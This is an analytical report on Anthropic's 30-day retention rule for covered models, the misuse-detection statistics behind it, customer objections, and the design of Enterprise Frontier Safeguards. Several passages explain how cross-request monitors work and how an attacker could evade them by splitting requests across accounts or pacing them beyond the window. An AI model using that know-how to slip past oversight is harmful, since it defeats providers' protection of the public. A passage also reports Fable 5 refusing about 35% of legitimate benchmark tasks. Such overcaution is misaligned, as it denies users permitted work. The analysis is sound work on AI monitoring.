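| Requests pooled | Gap, in standard deviations of the average | Share of misuse caught |
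|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | About 0.3% |
| 100 | 3.0 | About 46% |
| 200 | 4.2 | About 88% |
| 400 | 6.0 | Over 99% |

This comparison slightly understates how well the single-request alarm works, because an attacker who sends 200 requests could set it off with any one of them. It would go off at least once for about 41% of such attackers, but also for about 18% of innocent customers who sent 200 requests. If the provider raised the alarm's threshold so that it went off for only 0.1% of those customers, it would catch about 0.4% of the attackers, compared with 88% for pooling.

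The example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the scores are independent, so that a high score on one innocent request doesn't make a high score on the next more likely. Real customers' scores are not independent. A security firm that tests its clients' defences will regularly get high scores, and averaging does not remove them. If scores from the same account have a correlation of even 0.05, pooling 200 requests catches under 4% of misuse, and storing more requests hardly helps. A real system would need some other way to tell the security firm from the attacker.

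The second assumption is that the provider can link the requests. If the attacker splits the 200 requests evenly among ten accounts, each account has about a 4% chance of triggering the alarm. To bring the chance of detection back to 88%, the provider has to work out that the ten accounts belong together.

### Why someone has to check the flags

Suppose the provider monitors a million innocent cases and ten cases of misuse, where a case is 200 requests from one account. The detector flags 0.1% of the innocent cases, which is about 1,000 false alarms, and catches about nine of the ten cases of misuse. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is therefore genuine, even though the detector is quite good.

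A provider that blocked every flagged account would cut off about 1,000 honest customers in order to stop nine attackers. Someone has to look at the flags first. Anthropic makes the same point without numbers, writing that a person still adds value by "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". (Under EFS, that person can be one of the customer's own staff.)

Storing more data can reduce the work of checking false alarms. With 400 requests per case instead of 200, the provider could use a stricter alarm that cuts false alarms from 1,000 to about ten and still catches about 96% of misuse. Longer storage might therefore mean that people read fewer innocent customers' prompts, although this again assumes that the scores are independent.

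### The operations Anthropic cites

When Anthropic introduced the rule in June, it cited two of its earlier threat reports, one on espionage and one on extortion, as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests.

The espionage case supports the argument best. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Individual tasks looked legitimate, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. Detection still came too late to prevent break-ins.

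The extortion campaign took place in July 2025, and Anthropic disclosed it that August. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker stole data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, while The Hacker News quoted Anthropic as saying that some exceeded $500,000. It is unclear how Anthropic first noticed the campaign, so the case shows that large-scale misuse happens but not that detecting it requires stored data.

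Pogorelec's article on the EFS beta cites a more recent operation, from the September 2026 threat report. Chinese-speaking operators targeted about fifty organisations and obtained data from, or access to, at least three of them. Part of the operation ran for at least a month, but Anthropic does not give its total length. The company banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. It does not explain in its description of the case how it first noticed the group.

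All three operations used models that the 30-day rule does not cover. The two from 2025 took place before the Mythos class existed, and none of the cyber operations in the September report involved Fable or Mythos. The only misuse of those models in that report was one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic had not reported a cyberattack through Fable that stored data helped it catch, though Fable had been available for only part of the summer and its extra safeguards may have deterred attackers. The rule is a precaution, and Anthropic calls the approach "conservative". It is based on the idea that an attack Anthropic misses could do more damage with a stronger model.

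The attackers in these cases also probably used ordinary accounts, whose text Anthropic was already storing. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how much misuse goes unnoticed in ZDR customers' traffic. The stolen keys are more relevant, because a thief who steals a ZDR customer's key also gets that customer's privacy protections.

### Would scores or summaries be enough?

The worked example requires 200 scores and a label for the account, but not the text of any prompt. Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR, and an older Anthropic page, *Data input controls and audit*, gave a seven-year retention period for such scores across all its products. If Anthropic could match scores to accounts, it could have added up each account's scores before June without storing anyone's prompts.

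In its September announcement, Anthropic rejects analysing each interaction and then immediately discarding the data. It doesn't discuss the middle option of discarding the text but keeping the scores. This is a gap in the argument, because banks and law firms would find that option much easier to accept.

Scores alone would probably miss a lot of misuse. In the password example, each check might get an ordinary score. The checks are suspicious because the companies are unrelated, and a score does not record a company's name. Two accounts might also be attacking the same target in nearly the same words, but their scores would not show it.

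Stored text also lets a provider recheck past activity. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. It can run an improved classifier over a month of stored prompts and perhaps find activity that the old one missed. If it has kept only the old scores, it can detect that kind of activity only in future traffic. Reviewers also need the text to check flags, because they can't tell from a high score alone whether the user is a security firm or a criminal.

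Storing only a summary of each session would be a compromise. The summary could record that an account had tested passwords at a named company, without including the passwords or any documents. But the provider would have to decide what to include before knowing which details would matter. A summary of a confidential merger plan would also be confidential, and a reviewer without the original could not tell whether the summary was wrong.

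The case for keeping full text is strong for linking accounts and checking alarms. It is weaker for raising the first alarm, because scores or simple counts could sometimes do that. A provider could perhaps keep scores for all traffic and store text only from accounts whose total scores begin to rise. It would lose the earlier prompts from those accounts, which is a serious drawback if the attack is fast.

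To detect misuse, Anthropic's software has to be able to read many requests together, but Anthropic itself doesn't have to store them. EFS relies on this distinction. OpenAI also accepts that providers need to monitor across requests, though its system handles the content differently.

### Why 30 days?

Anthropic has not given a specific reason for choosing 30 days. In September, it wrote only that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", which could mean a week or a year. Most likely, Anthropic chose 30 days because that was already its usual retention period. It labels 30-day retention "standard" in its settings for business accounts, so the rule moved ZDR customers to an arrangement its systems already supported.

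Thirty days fits the published cases reasonably well. It would cover all three weeks of activity on the stolen key and nearly all of the month-long campaign, and it would leave time for an investigation as long as the one into the espionage campaign. A seven-day window would hold only a third of the activity on the stolen key at any one time.

Detecting fast attacks, however, requires far less than 30 days of stored data. At the espionage campaign's peak, the attackers sent several requests per second, according to Anthropic. At that speed they would send 200 within minutes, so even a system that kept text for one day could have pooled them. The longer period helps mainly with slow attacks. In the worked example, an attacker would have to send about seven misuse requests a day to reach 200 within 30 days. At one a day, the pool would never exceed 30, and the chance of detection would be about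 7%.

A patient attacker could still evade detection by spreading an attack over more than 30 days, but a window of several months would store far more innocent text. Thirty days is a plausible compromise, but so is 14 or 60. The two-year exception for flagged data weakens the case for the longer periods, because after 30 days Anthropic loses only the unflagged text around the flagged material, though some of that text might have turned out to belong to the same attack.

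### Detection rates

Anthropic does not appear to have published detection rates with and without stored data. Its September announcement and help pages on the rule contain none.

Anthropic could probably produce a rough comparison from operations it has already uncovered. It would run its single-request classifiers on the traffic from each operation and record which operations they flagged, then repeat the test with requests pooled over a day, a week and 30 days. The results would favour storage somewhat, because the sample can't include operations that nobody has found. Anthropic might want to keep exact thresholds secret, since attackers could use them to pace their requests, but overall percentages would reveal much less. Without such figures, customers can't tell whether 30 days of storage raises the detection rate from 80% to 85% or from 5% to 85%.

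## Why did customers object?

Most objections were about who would hold the data and who could read it. Few of the customers who objected seem to have disputed that monitoring is useful. In September, Anthropic wrote that the businesses it had consulted "generally understood" the case for storing data.

### Contracts that didn't cover the best model

Companies with zero data retention (ZDR) may have told their own customers that their AI provider stored nothing. On 9 June, they learned that ZDR did not cover the most capable model on general sale. The next day, Forrester, which advises large companies on technology, called the change "a huge adjustment for enterprises" in its post *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

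Existing agreements continued to apply to older models, and a company that never switched retention on could carry on as before, so Anthropic did not literally break its contracts. The stronger objection is that a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement is worth less if the provider can exclude each new flagship model, and Anthropic alone decides which models to exclude. A company that had built its software around Claude, expecting to upgrade whenever a better model came out, now had to give up either the upgrade or zero data retention.

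### Trade secrets in a competitor's hands

Some customers compete with Anthropic. Cognition and Factory both sell AI programming agents, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, and both handle other companies' source code. In a statement for Anthropic's September announcement, Factory described its customers' code and data as "some of their most valuable intellectual property". According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Microsoft had a similar worry that if Anthropic's safety systems flagged a prompt, a rival might see customer data or company details in it during the investigation.

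Anthropic's promise not to train on the data, or use it for anything unrelated to safety, answers part of the objection, but it doesn't help if a hacker or a dishonest employee takes the data. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report, Anthropic's protections for its model weights are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and probably the company's most valuable secret. Customers' prompts may have different protections, but those are unlikely to be much stronger.

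For trade secrets, a leak is a bigger risk than losing legal protection. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and a confidentiality agreement with a supplier normally qualifies. But if source code leaks, winning a lawsuit can't make it secret again.

### Confidentiality in banks, law firms and health care

Customers in regulated industries told Anthropic that their own staff should do any human review of flagged material. Anthropic gave privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports as examples of information that only certain people may see.

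For customers that track who knows their confidential information, human review was probably a bigger problem than the length of storage. Suppose a bank is advising on an unannounced takeover. It tracks everyone who knows about the deal, because any of them could trade on the information. If a classifier wrongly flags a prompt about the takeover, an Anthropic reviewer whom the bank hasn't cleared may learn of it. Deleting the prompt on day 30 doesn't help, because the reviewer has already read it.

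Some trade reports went further and treated the storage itself as illegal. Willing wrote that regulated businesses had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data "violates privacy frameworks" and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. She did not cite any article of the GDPR or any regulator's decision.

That claim is too broad. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, so much proprietary data, such as a product design, falls outside it. Nor does it forbid a supplier to store personal data. The main rules for the industries involved mostly set conditions:

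| Customer | Main requirement | Is 30-day storage by a supplier allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses handling personal data under the GDPR | A lawful purpose, a contract with the supplier, and no storage for longer than the purpose needs | Yes, if it meets those conditions |
| American hospitals and health insurers | Under HIPAA, a contract with any supplier that handles patient data for them | Yes, under such a contract |
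| American law firms | Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6, reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information | Usually, but a client can forbid it |
| American banks | Under regulators' 2023 guidance, checks on suppliers before signing and monitoring afterwards | Yes, if the bank is satisfied with the checks |

Customers could make a more careful objection under Article 28 of the GDPR, which allows a processor to handle personal data only on the customer's instructions. A processor that decides the purpose itself counts as a controller and has more legal duties. Anthropic stores the data partly to protect outsiders from attack, which looks more like Anthropic's purpose than the customer's. Anthropic could reply that customers agree to the monitoring when they accept Section F, and that the monitoring protects them too. Customers could also dispute whether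 30 days is necessary, since Anthropic hasn't published evidence that 30 days works better than 14.

A lawyer would need to weigh these arguments, and a cautious legal department might well refuse in the meantime. JetStream's *AI Advisory* (2026), a security company's notice to businesses, is more accurate than Willing's claim. It warned users in medicine, finance and law about the rule, and repeated the warning when Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

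### The work of approving a new data holder

The most common objection may have been the amount of work the change created. Anthropic acknowledged that adding another "trusted data vendor" takes a large company a lot of effort. Such a company has to notify all its own customers, update its contracts with them, and check the new arrangement against its internal rules on how suppliers store and audit sensitive data.

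Under the GDPR, a software company that handles personal data on its customers' behalf needs their authorisation to bring in another processor. If they have given general authorisation in advance, the company must still tell them about each addition and give them a chance to object. An objection from one large customer can delay the change for a product that thousands of others use.

The amount of work the change created depended on how a company bought Claude. A direct customer mainly had to correct what it had said about storage. It should already have listed Anthropic as a supplier, because answering a prompt counts as processing even if Anthropic stores nothing. Amazon Bedrock customers had more to do, because they might have to add Anthropic as a new processor, which many of them had probably chosen Bedrock to avoid.

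### Named refusals

Microsoft is the best-known case, but the evidence is second-hand. On 10 June, Reuters cited a report by The Verge, a technology news site, that Microsoft was limiting employees' use of Fable 5. The Verge's unnamed sources said Microsoft had told staff that its lawyers were evaluating the new retention terms. Windows Central, also drawing on The Verge, called the restriction a temporary ban. It can't have made much difference at first, because Anthropic suspended the model for everyone two days later.

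The ARC Prize Foundation's refusal to test Fable 5 is better documented. The foundation runs ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that test whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. It keeps some puzzles private because a developer that obtained them could train a model on the answers. ARC Prize states on its site that it requires zero data retention (ZDR) agreements with every model provider it tests. In June, it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. The foundation offered to publish results if it could run the tests without handing over the puzzles.

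ARC Prize objected because a benchmark is useful only if people trust that no developer has seen the questions, not because of privacy law or client confidentiality. Anthropic had already promised not to train on the stored data, but a developer's promise is weaker protection than the developer not having the questions. The refusal also hurt Anthropic, which launched its best public model without a verified score on a well-known independent test.

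The refusal did not extend to Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 1 September, gives ARC Prize's verified scores as 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic does not state there what data terms applied, but ARC Prize probably got zero data retention (ZDR), since its published rule requires it. Fable 5 also seems to have received a score on the newest version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, judging by the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, though the headline doesn't establish who ran the test or on which puzzles.

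Not every large customer objected. At launch, Anthropic published endorsements of its approach from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data software company, and Stripe, a payments company, though Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish. Stripe had supported the original rule, but by September it was also praising EFS because EFS would let it keep its conversation logs in its own AWS environment.

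### Anthropic's case in the August risk report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, assesses whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe. In a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic warned about lost business, then said it accepted that risk because the rule was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

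Anthropic also argued that the rule protects the customers who dislike it. Someone who steals an account or API key can use it against the customer's own systems, employees or clients. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the report, Anthropic had seen such attacks and caught several only by looking across many requests over time. This is more direct evidence for storing data than the espionage and extortion cases, because Anthropic says it would otherwise have missed those several attacks.

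It is weaker evidence for extending storage to ZDR customers. The report covers events up to 15 July, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Because of the suspension, the 30-day rule had by then applied to available models for less than three weeks in total, so Anthropic probably caught most of these attacks in traffic it was already storing under its standard terms. It is still reasonable to expect similar thefts among ZDR customers, whose keys are no harder to steal.

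ai.rud.is accepted that storing logs is ordinary security practice. But the blogger also thought Anthropic was putting its own ability to detect attacks ahead of its customers' wishes, and predicted that highly regulated companies would start to leave. Within weeks, some of those companies were publicly endorsing EFS, so the prediction looks wrong for at least the largest ones.

### How much business did Anthropic lose?

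Neither Anthropic nor its critics appear to have published a figure for lost or delayed use. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* states that "many businesses declined to use Fable 5" because of the rule, but gives no number and names only ARC Prize. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a "relatively low adoption rate" for Fable 5 on his blog, thezvi, also without a number.

Even a reliable adoption figure would be hard to interpret, because customers could have stayed away from Fable 5 for reasons other than data retention. The model was offline for much of its first month, and its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, because it mistook science questions for dangerous ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it said it was responding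 to complaints about "price, data retention, and safeguards", as Willing reports.

Customers who refused the rule may also have lost less than the dispute suggests. By September they could use Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic has not designated as a covered model. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, a test in which judges compare two models' work on professional tasks without knowing which model produced it. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often judges will prefer one model's work to the other's.

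| Model | Under the 30-day rule? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes | 1723 |
| Opus 5 | No | 1824 |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | 1853 |

By the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer Opus 5's work to Fable 5's about 64% of the time, and Fable 5.1's work to Opus 5's only about 54% of the time. Fable 5.1 has a bigger lead on some other tests. But for ordinary office work, a bank that stayed on Opus models was at a real disadvantage only until Opus 5 came out.

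### What pushed Anthropic to offer an alternative?

The people involved credit talks with customers, which are the best explanation for EFS itself. PYMNTS reports that Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative. Bloomberg's source similarly described months of work with highly regulated industries. These accounts all favour Anthropic, but the customers' public statements support them, and a system that has to work with several cloud companies takes time to design.

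OpenAI's announcement on 19 August came too late to have prompted that work, though it may have made Anthropic more willing to discuss it. In a post the next day, Sholto Douglas presented the two systems as separate routes to the same conclusion, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Only five days before OpenAI's announcement, the risk report had described this danger, that a competitor would not follow.

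Commentators have also pointed to Anthropic's expected share offering. PYMNTS mentions it alongside CNBC's observation that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses. Nobody at Anthropic has publicly given the offering as a reason. A company about to sell shares wants to keep its largest customers, but it would want that anyway, and a serious attack carried out through one of its models would also hurt the sale.

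The temporary exemption is better evidence of commercial pressure than EFS is. EFS keeps the monitoring and changes who holds the data, so it fits Anthropic's view that stored data is essential. The exemption let eligible customers use Fable with no stored data. Anthropic announced it on 1 September, 18 days after calling retention essential and 13 days after OpenAI promised ZDR on its own best models. The exemption was narrow, which limited the risk, but it still left a gap in Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic could have avoided that gap by making those customers wait for EFS. The most likely reason it accepted the gap is that it did not want them to try OpenAI in the meantime.

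## How does monitoring work when the customer holds the data?

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), automated systems still read a customer's prompts and the model's outputs across many requests, but the customer can hold the stored copy.

### From the prompt to the stored copy

Suppose a bank that uses every part of EFS sends loan documents to Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's own API. Anthropic's servers hold the documents in memory in readable form while the model works on them. The classifiers that check single requests presumably still run at this point, since Pogorelec describes the new monitoring as an added layer. Anthropic then returns the answer.

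Anthropic sends a copy of the prompt and the answer to file storage in the bank's own account with Amazon or Google. It calls the material it sends there "Sealed Safety Data". The cloud company owns the hardware, but the bank decides which people and programs may open the files and sets up the log that records who did.

Pogorelec, citing Anthropic's article on the beta, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. This implies that the provider holds the text for some time beforehand. That hardly matters if the transfer takes seconds, but it would matter more if a fault in the bank's storage left a day's prompts waiting on Anthropic's machines.

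The bank encrypts the stored text with its own key, so the monitoring software needs the bank's permission both to open the files and to decrypt them. If the key works like Anthropic's existing customer-managed keys, the bank's cloud account will log each request to decrypt the data.

### Reading across requests

On this route Anthropic runs the monitoring. Its software analyses a rolling window of the bank's traffic, looking for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone is using stolen or leaked credentials. It can also pick up an AI agent that goes beyond what its user intended. (OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a rival system with a similar purpose, Private Safety Processing.)

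With EFS, the software can go back to a prompt from last week if a request today makes that prompt look suspicious, which was not possible with the classifier results that Anthropic kept under older zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

The window is probably 30 days long. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that companies must keep prompts and responses in their own storage for 30 days. This suggests that the general 30-day rule also applies to customers' storage, but the evidence isn't strong because the article misdates that rule to September. If the article is right about the 30 days, the bank can delete each day's text once it is 30 days old, and Anthropic has no copy to delete.

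Pogorelec writes that only automated systems on the provider's side have access to the conversations, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review them. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies use the text to train models or classifiers. This is stronger than Anthropic's promise in June, which ruled out training new Claude models and any use unrelated to safety. The June promise did not rule out training misuse classifiers, because that is a safety purpose.

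### What a Safety Case contains

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which is the alert record for the customer. (In AI governance, a "safety case" is an argument that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's term means something else.)

A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts, so the Safety Case must help the team find them. It presumably identifies the requests, the account or API key that sent them, and the suspected kind of misuse. For example, it might report that one key sent 140 requests over nine days that together looked like password testing against outside companies, and give a reference number for each request.

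The bank can collect Safety Cases from its cloud storage or have its software fetch them through an API. It can then feed them into its security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers alerts and logs from across the company's computers so that analysts can search them together. The bank could then compare a Safety Case with its other records. If the key in question was sending requests at three in the morning from a server the bank doesn't own, someone probably stole it.

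Leaving the text out of alerts helps keep it confidential. Many analysts may have access to a company's SIEM system, and some may work for an outside contractor. If alerts included prompts, one false alarm about an unannounced takeover could reveal the deal to all of them. Without the text, a junior analyst can see the alert, and the bank can let only someone cleared for the deal open the transcript.

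### The customer's investigation

The bank's own staff then read the flagged conversations and decide whether the misuse is real. If it is, they can cancel the stolen key, shut down the agent or question the employee. Under the June rule, Anthropic's approved reviewers did this first reading. Help Net Security points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself.

The queue doesn't have to be long. In the earlier worked example, a case was 200 requests from one account, and 0.1% of innocent cases set off a false alarm. At that rate, a company that sent two million innocent requests a month would have 10,000 cases and about ten false alarms. One analyst could handle that, but a company whose normal work resembles hacking, such as a security firm, should expect far more false alarms.

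Finally, the security team reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi. Anthropic did not include this step in its September announcement, which said that flags go to the customer, whose "people take it from there". The report is useful because Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations to check whether an alarm was correct. Even a one-word verdict on each case would let Anthropic estimate how many of its alarms are false. A fuller account of an attack would help more, but the customer would have to reveal more of what happened.

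Anthropic still applies the two-year exception for flagged material to customers with ZDR, which seems to conflict with Pogorelec's claim that providers keep no copies. Both could be true only if the exception applies to sessions that a classifier flags before the transfer.

### The three options

The bank in the example chose everything, but customers can choose the three parts of EFS separately.

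| Part of EFS | If the customer chooses it | If the customer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Own storage | The text for monitoring goes to the customer's cloud account | Anthropic or the cloud company stores it |
| Own encryption keys | The customer can withdraw the key that unlocks the text | The customer relies on keys that a provider manages |
| Fully automated review | No provider staff read flagged text | The provider's reviewers may read flagged text |

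Some companies may want only the last of these. A law firm that already trusts Anthropic's storage could leave the data there and stop Anthropic's staff from reading it. The developer documentation calls this setting "Anthropic Human Review off" and lists its effects separately from those of EFS with ZDR, so the parts appear to have stayed separate in the beta, as Anthropic planned in September.

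In September, Anthropic also promised that none of the three would change the model's behaviour, API prices or request limits, but it made no such promise about features. Customers who use EFS with ZDR lose the batch service and Claude Managed Agents, and so do customers who only turn off human review. The law firm would therefore lose both, even though Anthropic would still store its data.

Customers who have EFS with ZDR also lose structured outputs on covered models if they use their own key. Structured outputs make the model's answer fit a format the customer has defined, such as a form with fixed fields, so that other software can process it reliably. A bank that uses Fable to extract figures from thousands of loan applications might miss this feature more than batch processing. Anthropic normally keeps the format, though not the prompt, for up to 24 hours after its last use, which may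 be why the feature doesn't work with a customer's key.

Other features still work but take data outside the arrangement. File uploads, code execution and the connector that links Claude to outside tools each have their own data retention rules. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features.

Web search is easier to overlook. The older version of Claude's search tool qualifies for EFS with ZDR. Newer versions filter the results by running code, which doesn't qualify, so a developer has to turn the filtering off. The same is true of the tool that fetches web pages. A customer would therefore need to check its developers' tool settings as well as its storage.

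A company doesn't have to move everything to EFS at once. Anthropic's documentation refers to individual workspaces on EFS, so a company could presumably use Fable in one workspace and keep the older form of ZDR for Opus in another.

### Differences between the routes

In September, Anthropic wrote that the controls were designed to work the same way whether customers came to Anthropic directly or through a cloud company. In the beta, who runs the monitoring depends on which of these routes the customer uses.

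| Route | Who runs the monitoring | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, bought directly | Anthropic | In beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | In beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | In beta |
| Google Cloud, version managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | In beta |
| Google Cloud, version managed by Google | Google | In beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not yet clear | "Coming soon" |

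A Bedrock customer's prompts, for example, would go from AWS's model servers to the customer's storage on AWS, where AWS's systems would read them. This suits a company that chose Bedrock to avoid dealing with Anthropic as a second data processor. It also means Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google to run the monitoring well.

On Bedrock, AWS now grants ZDR on covered models to customers who are eligible for EFS. It then adds "none", the no-storage setting, to the settings the model accepts. A company that forbids storage across its AWS organisation can keep that policy and still use Fable.

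That setting means AWS writes nothing to lasting storage, which fits the temporary exemption better than the permanent system. Before the beta, AWS planned to end that exemption on 31 December 2026. The beta has since brought customer-controlled storage and keys to Bedrock, according to Pogorelec. Eligible customers that don't want AWS to store their data should probably set up their own storage before 2027.

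The September plan also covered Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, the business plan that includes the chat interface. Neither is on Pogorelec's list of products in the beta. Anthropic's list of its posts, *Articles*, puts the beta announcement under "Claude Platform", the company's service for developers. Programmers who run Claude Code with an API key go through that platform, so EFS may well cover them. Employees who use the chat interface probably didn't have EFS yet.

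### Who can get it and what it costs

Anthropic's application page for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) lists no eligibility criteria, such as a minimum size or a particular industry, and states that filling in the form does not guarantee access. A company therefore can't tell from the page whether it is worth planning a product around EFS.

"Public beta" may suggest wider access than customers had. Anthropic had hoped to make EFS broadly available in the autumn, but in early December it was still admitting eligible customers in phases. It was also working on support for other companies' products, but only those that serve customers who are themselves eligible for EFS. So a small firm might not get this protection even if it buys from a software company that has it.

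Customers who use their own storage pay the cloud company for storage, reads and writes, and for moving data out of the cloud (an egress fee). The following estimate shows which of these charges could matter. It assumes a company sends a million requests a day, each with 100 kilobytes of text, and keeps everything for 30 days, which comes to 3,000 gigabytes. The prices are also assumed, and are roughly in line with what Amazon has long charged for standard storage.

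| Item | Assumed price | Monthly cost if the software reads each request once | Monthly cost if it rereads all 30 days every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 2.3 cents per gigabyte | $69 | $69 |
| Writes | 0.5 cents per thousand | $150 | $150 |
| Reads | 0.04 cents per thousand | $12 | $360 |
| Egress | 9 cents per gigabyte | $270 | $8,100 |
| Total | | $501 | $8,679 |

Storage is cheap even at this volume. The bill depends mostly on how often the monitoring software rereads old text and whether the text has to leave the cloud to be reread. On Bedrock, the text stays inside Amazon's environment, so there might be no egress charge.

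Either total is small compared with the cost of using the model. A hundred kilobytes of English is about 25,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. At just one dollar per million tokens, the company in the example would pay $25,000 a day. For most customers, staff time spent on setup and alerts will probably cost more than the storage.

### Who helped design it

Anthropic's account of the design work starts with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which is unrelated to the ARC Prize Foundation. The security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo are among its members. According to the group's statement in Anthropic's September announcement, eight members worked with the company on four questions:

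- Who holds the data?
- Who holds the keys?
- What can the automated review see?
- When may a human look?

Customers can now choose their own answers to the first two, and they can keep the provider's staff out of the review. But the automated review apparently reads the full text whichever options a customer picks, and none of the three parts of EFS lets a customer hide a sensitive project from it.

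Anthropic also names Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa as companies that helped check whether the design would work across industries. The wider group of more than 100 customers included manufacturers, retailers, telecom companies and public bodies.

Large companies already monitor for employees who misuse their access. Besides asking for their own storage and reviewers, customers wanted help extending this monitoring to AI agents. They also worried about whether Anthropic's automated systems would meet their regulators' standards. Sending alerts to the customer helps, because the company can show a regulator that its own staff investigated, but the alerts don't show how the software decides what to flag.

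The companies Anthropic names are mostly large firms or their suppliers, which may explain why the design suits a customer that already has a cloud account, its own encryption keys and a security team. A ten-person company that handles medical records might care just as much about privacy but have nobody to investigate a Safety Case.

Anthropic published statements from many of these partners with its announcement. The statements describe what the partners wanted and expected, but they are not evidence that the system works, because they date from nearly three months before the beta. FIS, which supplies technology to banks, looked forward to keeping the data in its own account and having flags go straight to its security team. The data company Snowflake wanted to offer its customers Anthropic's best models on release day without breaking its promise to keep their data confidential.

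Cognition overstated the protection when it wrote that with EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side". Its customers' code still has to reach the model in readable form, and automated systems that Cognition doesn't run later read the stored copy. Wells Fargo was more accurate in writing that the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

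## What does the new arrangement leave exposed?

Monitoring software has to read text to check it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), systems that the customer doesn't run therefore read each prompt at least twice, first when the model answers it and again when the monitoring software opens the stored copy. Anthropic promises that its staff can't read that copy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that this is weaker than promising that its systems can't read it.

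The difference matters because people write and maintain the software. An engineer who changed the monitoring program, or a hacker who broke into it, might be able to make it copy text somewhere else. Anthropic presumably checks such changes, but customers have to trust that it does. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, they have to trust Amazon or Google instead.

Customers also depend on the provider's judgement about what to look for. In September, Anthropic put the word "including" before its list of what the software looks for, so the list may be incomplete. When the comparison with OpenAI came out, neither company had disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe. If Anthropic widened the search, a customer might find out only when a new kind of alert arrived.

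### What the customer's key can stop

The monitoring software has permission to use the customer's encryption key, so the key is no barrier to it.

| Event | Does the customer's key help? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies the encrypted files | Yes, the thief can't read them |
| A provider's employee tries to open the files directly | Yes, if only the monitoring software may use the key |
| Someone takes over the monitoring software | No, until the customer withdraws the key |
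| The software keeps a copy of text it has already read | No |

A security team could notice a sudden rise in the amount of text that the software decrypts by checking the log of Anthropic's operations with the customer's key. But the log can't show what the software did with the text afterwards. According to Anthropic, the product a customer uses determines which data the customer's key encrypts and which stays under Anthropic's own key.

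### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing means processing data inside a protected area of a chip that even the machine's operator can't look into. Remote attestation is proof, signed by the chip, of which program is running there. Together they could replace part of the trust in Anthropic with something a customer can check. A typical design would work like this:

1. The monitoring program loads into the protected area, where the chip encrypts its memory.
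2. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single line.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret that its manufacturer built in.
4. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved program.
5. If they match, the key service unlocks the text for that program only.

An engineer who secretly changed the program would change its fingerprint, and the key service would refuse to unlock anything.

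This would only partly close the gap. A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless, so someone the customer trusts has to inspect the code and check everything it can send out. Anthropic would be reluctant to show its detection methods to every customer, but an outside auditor could examine them in confidence. The customer also has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in chips of this kind.

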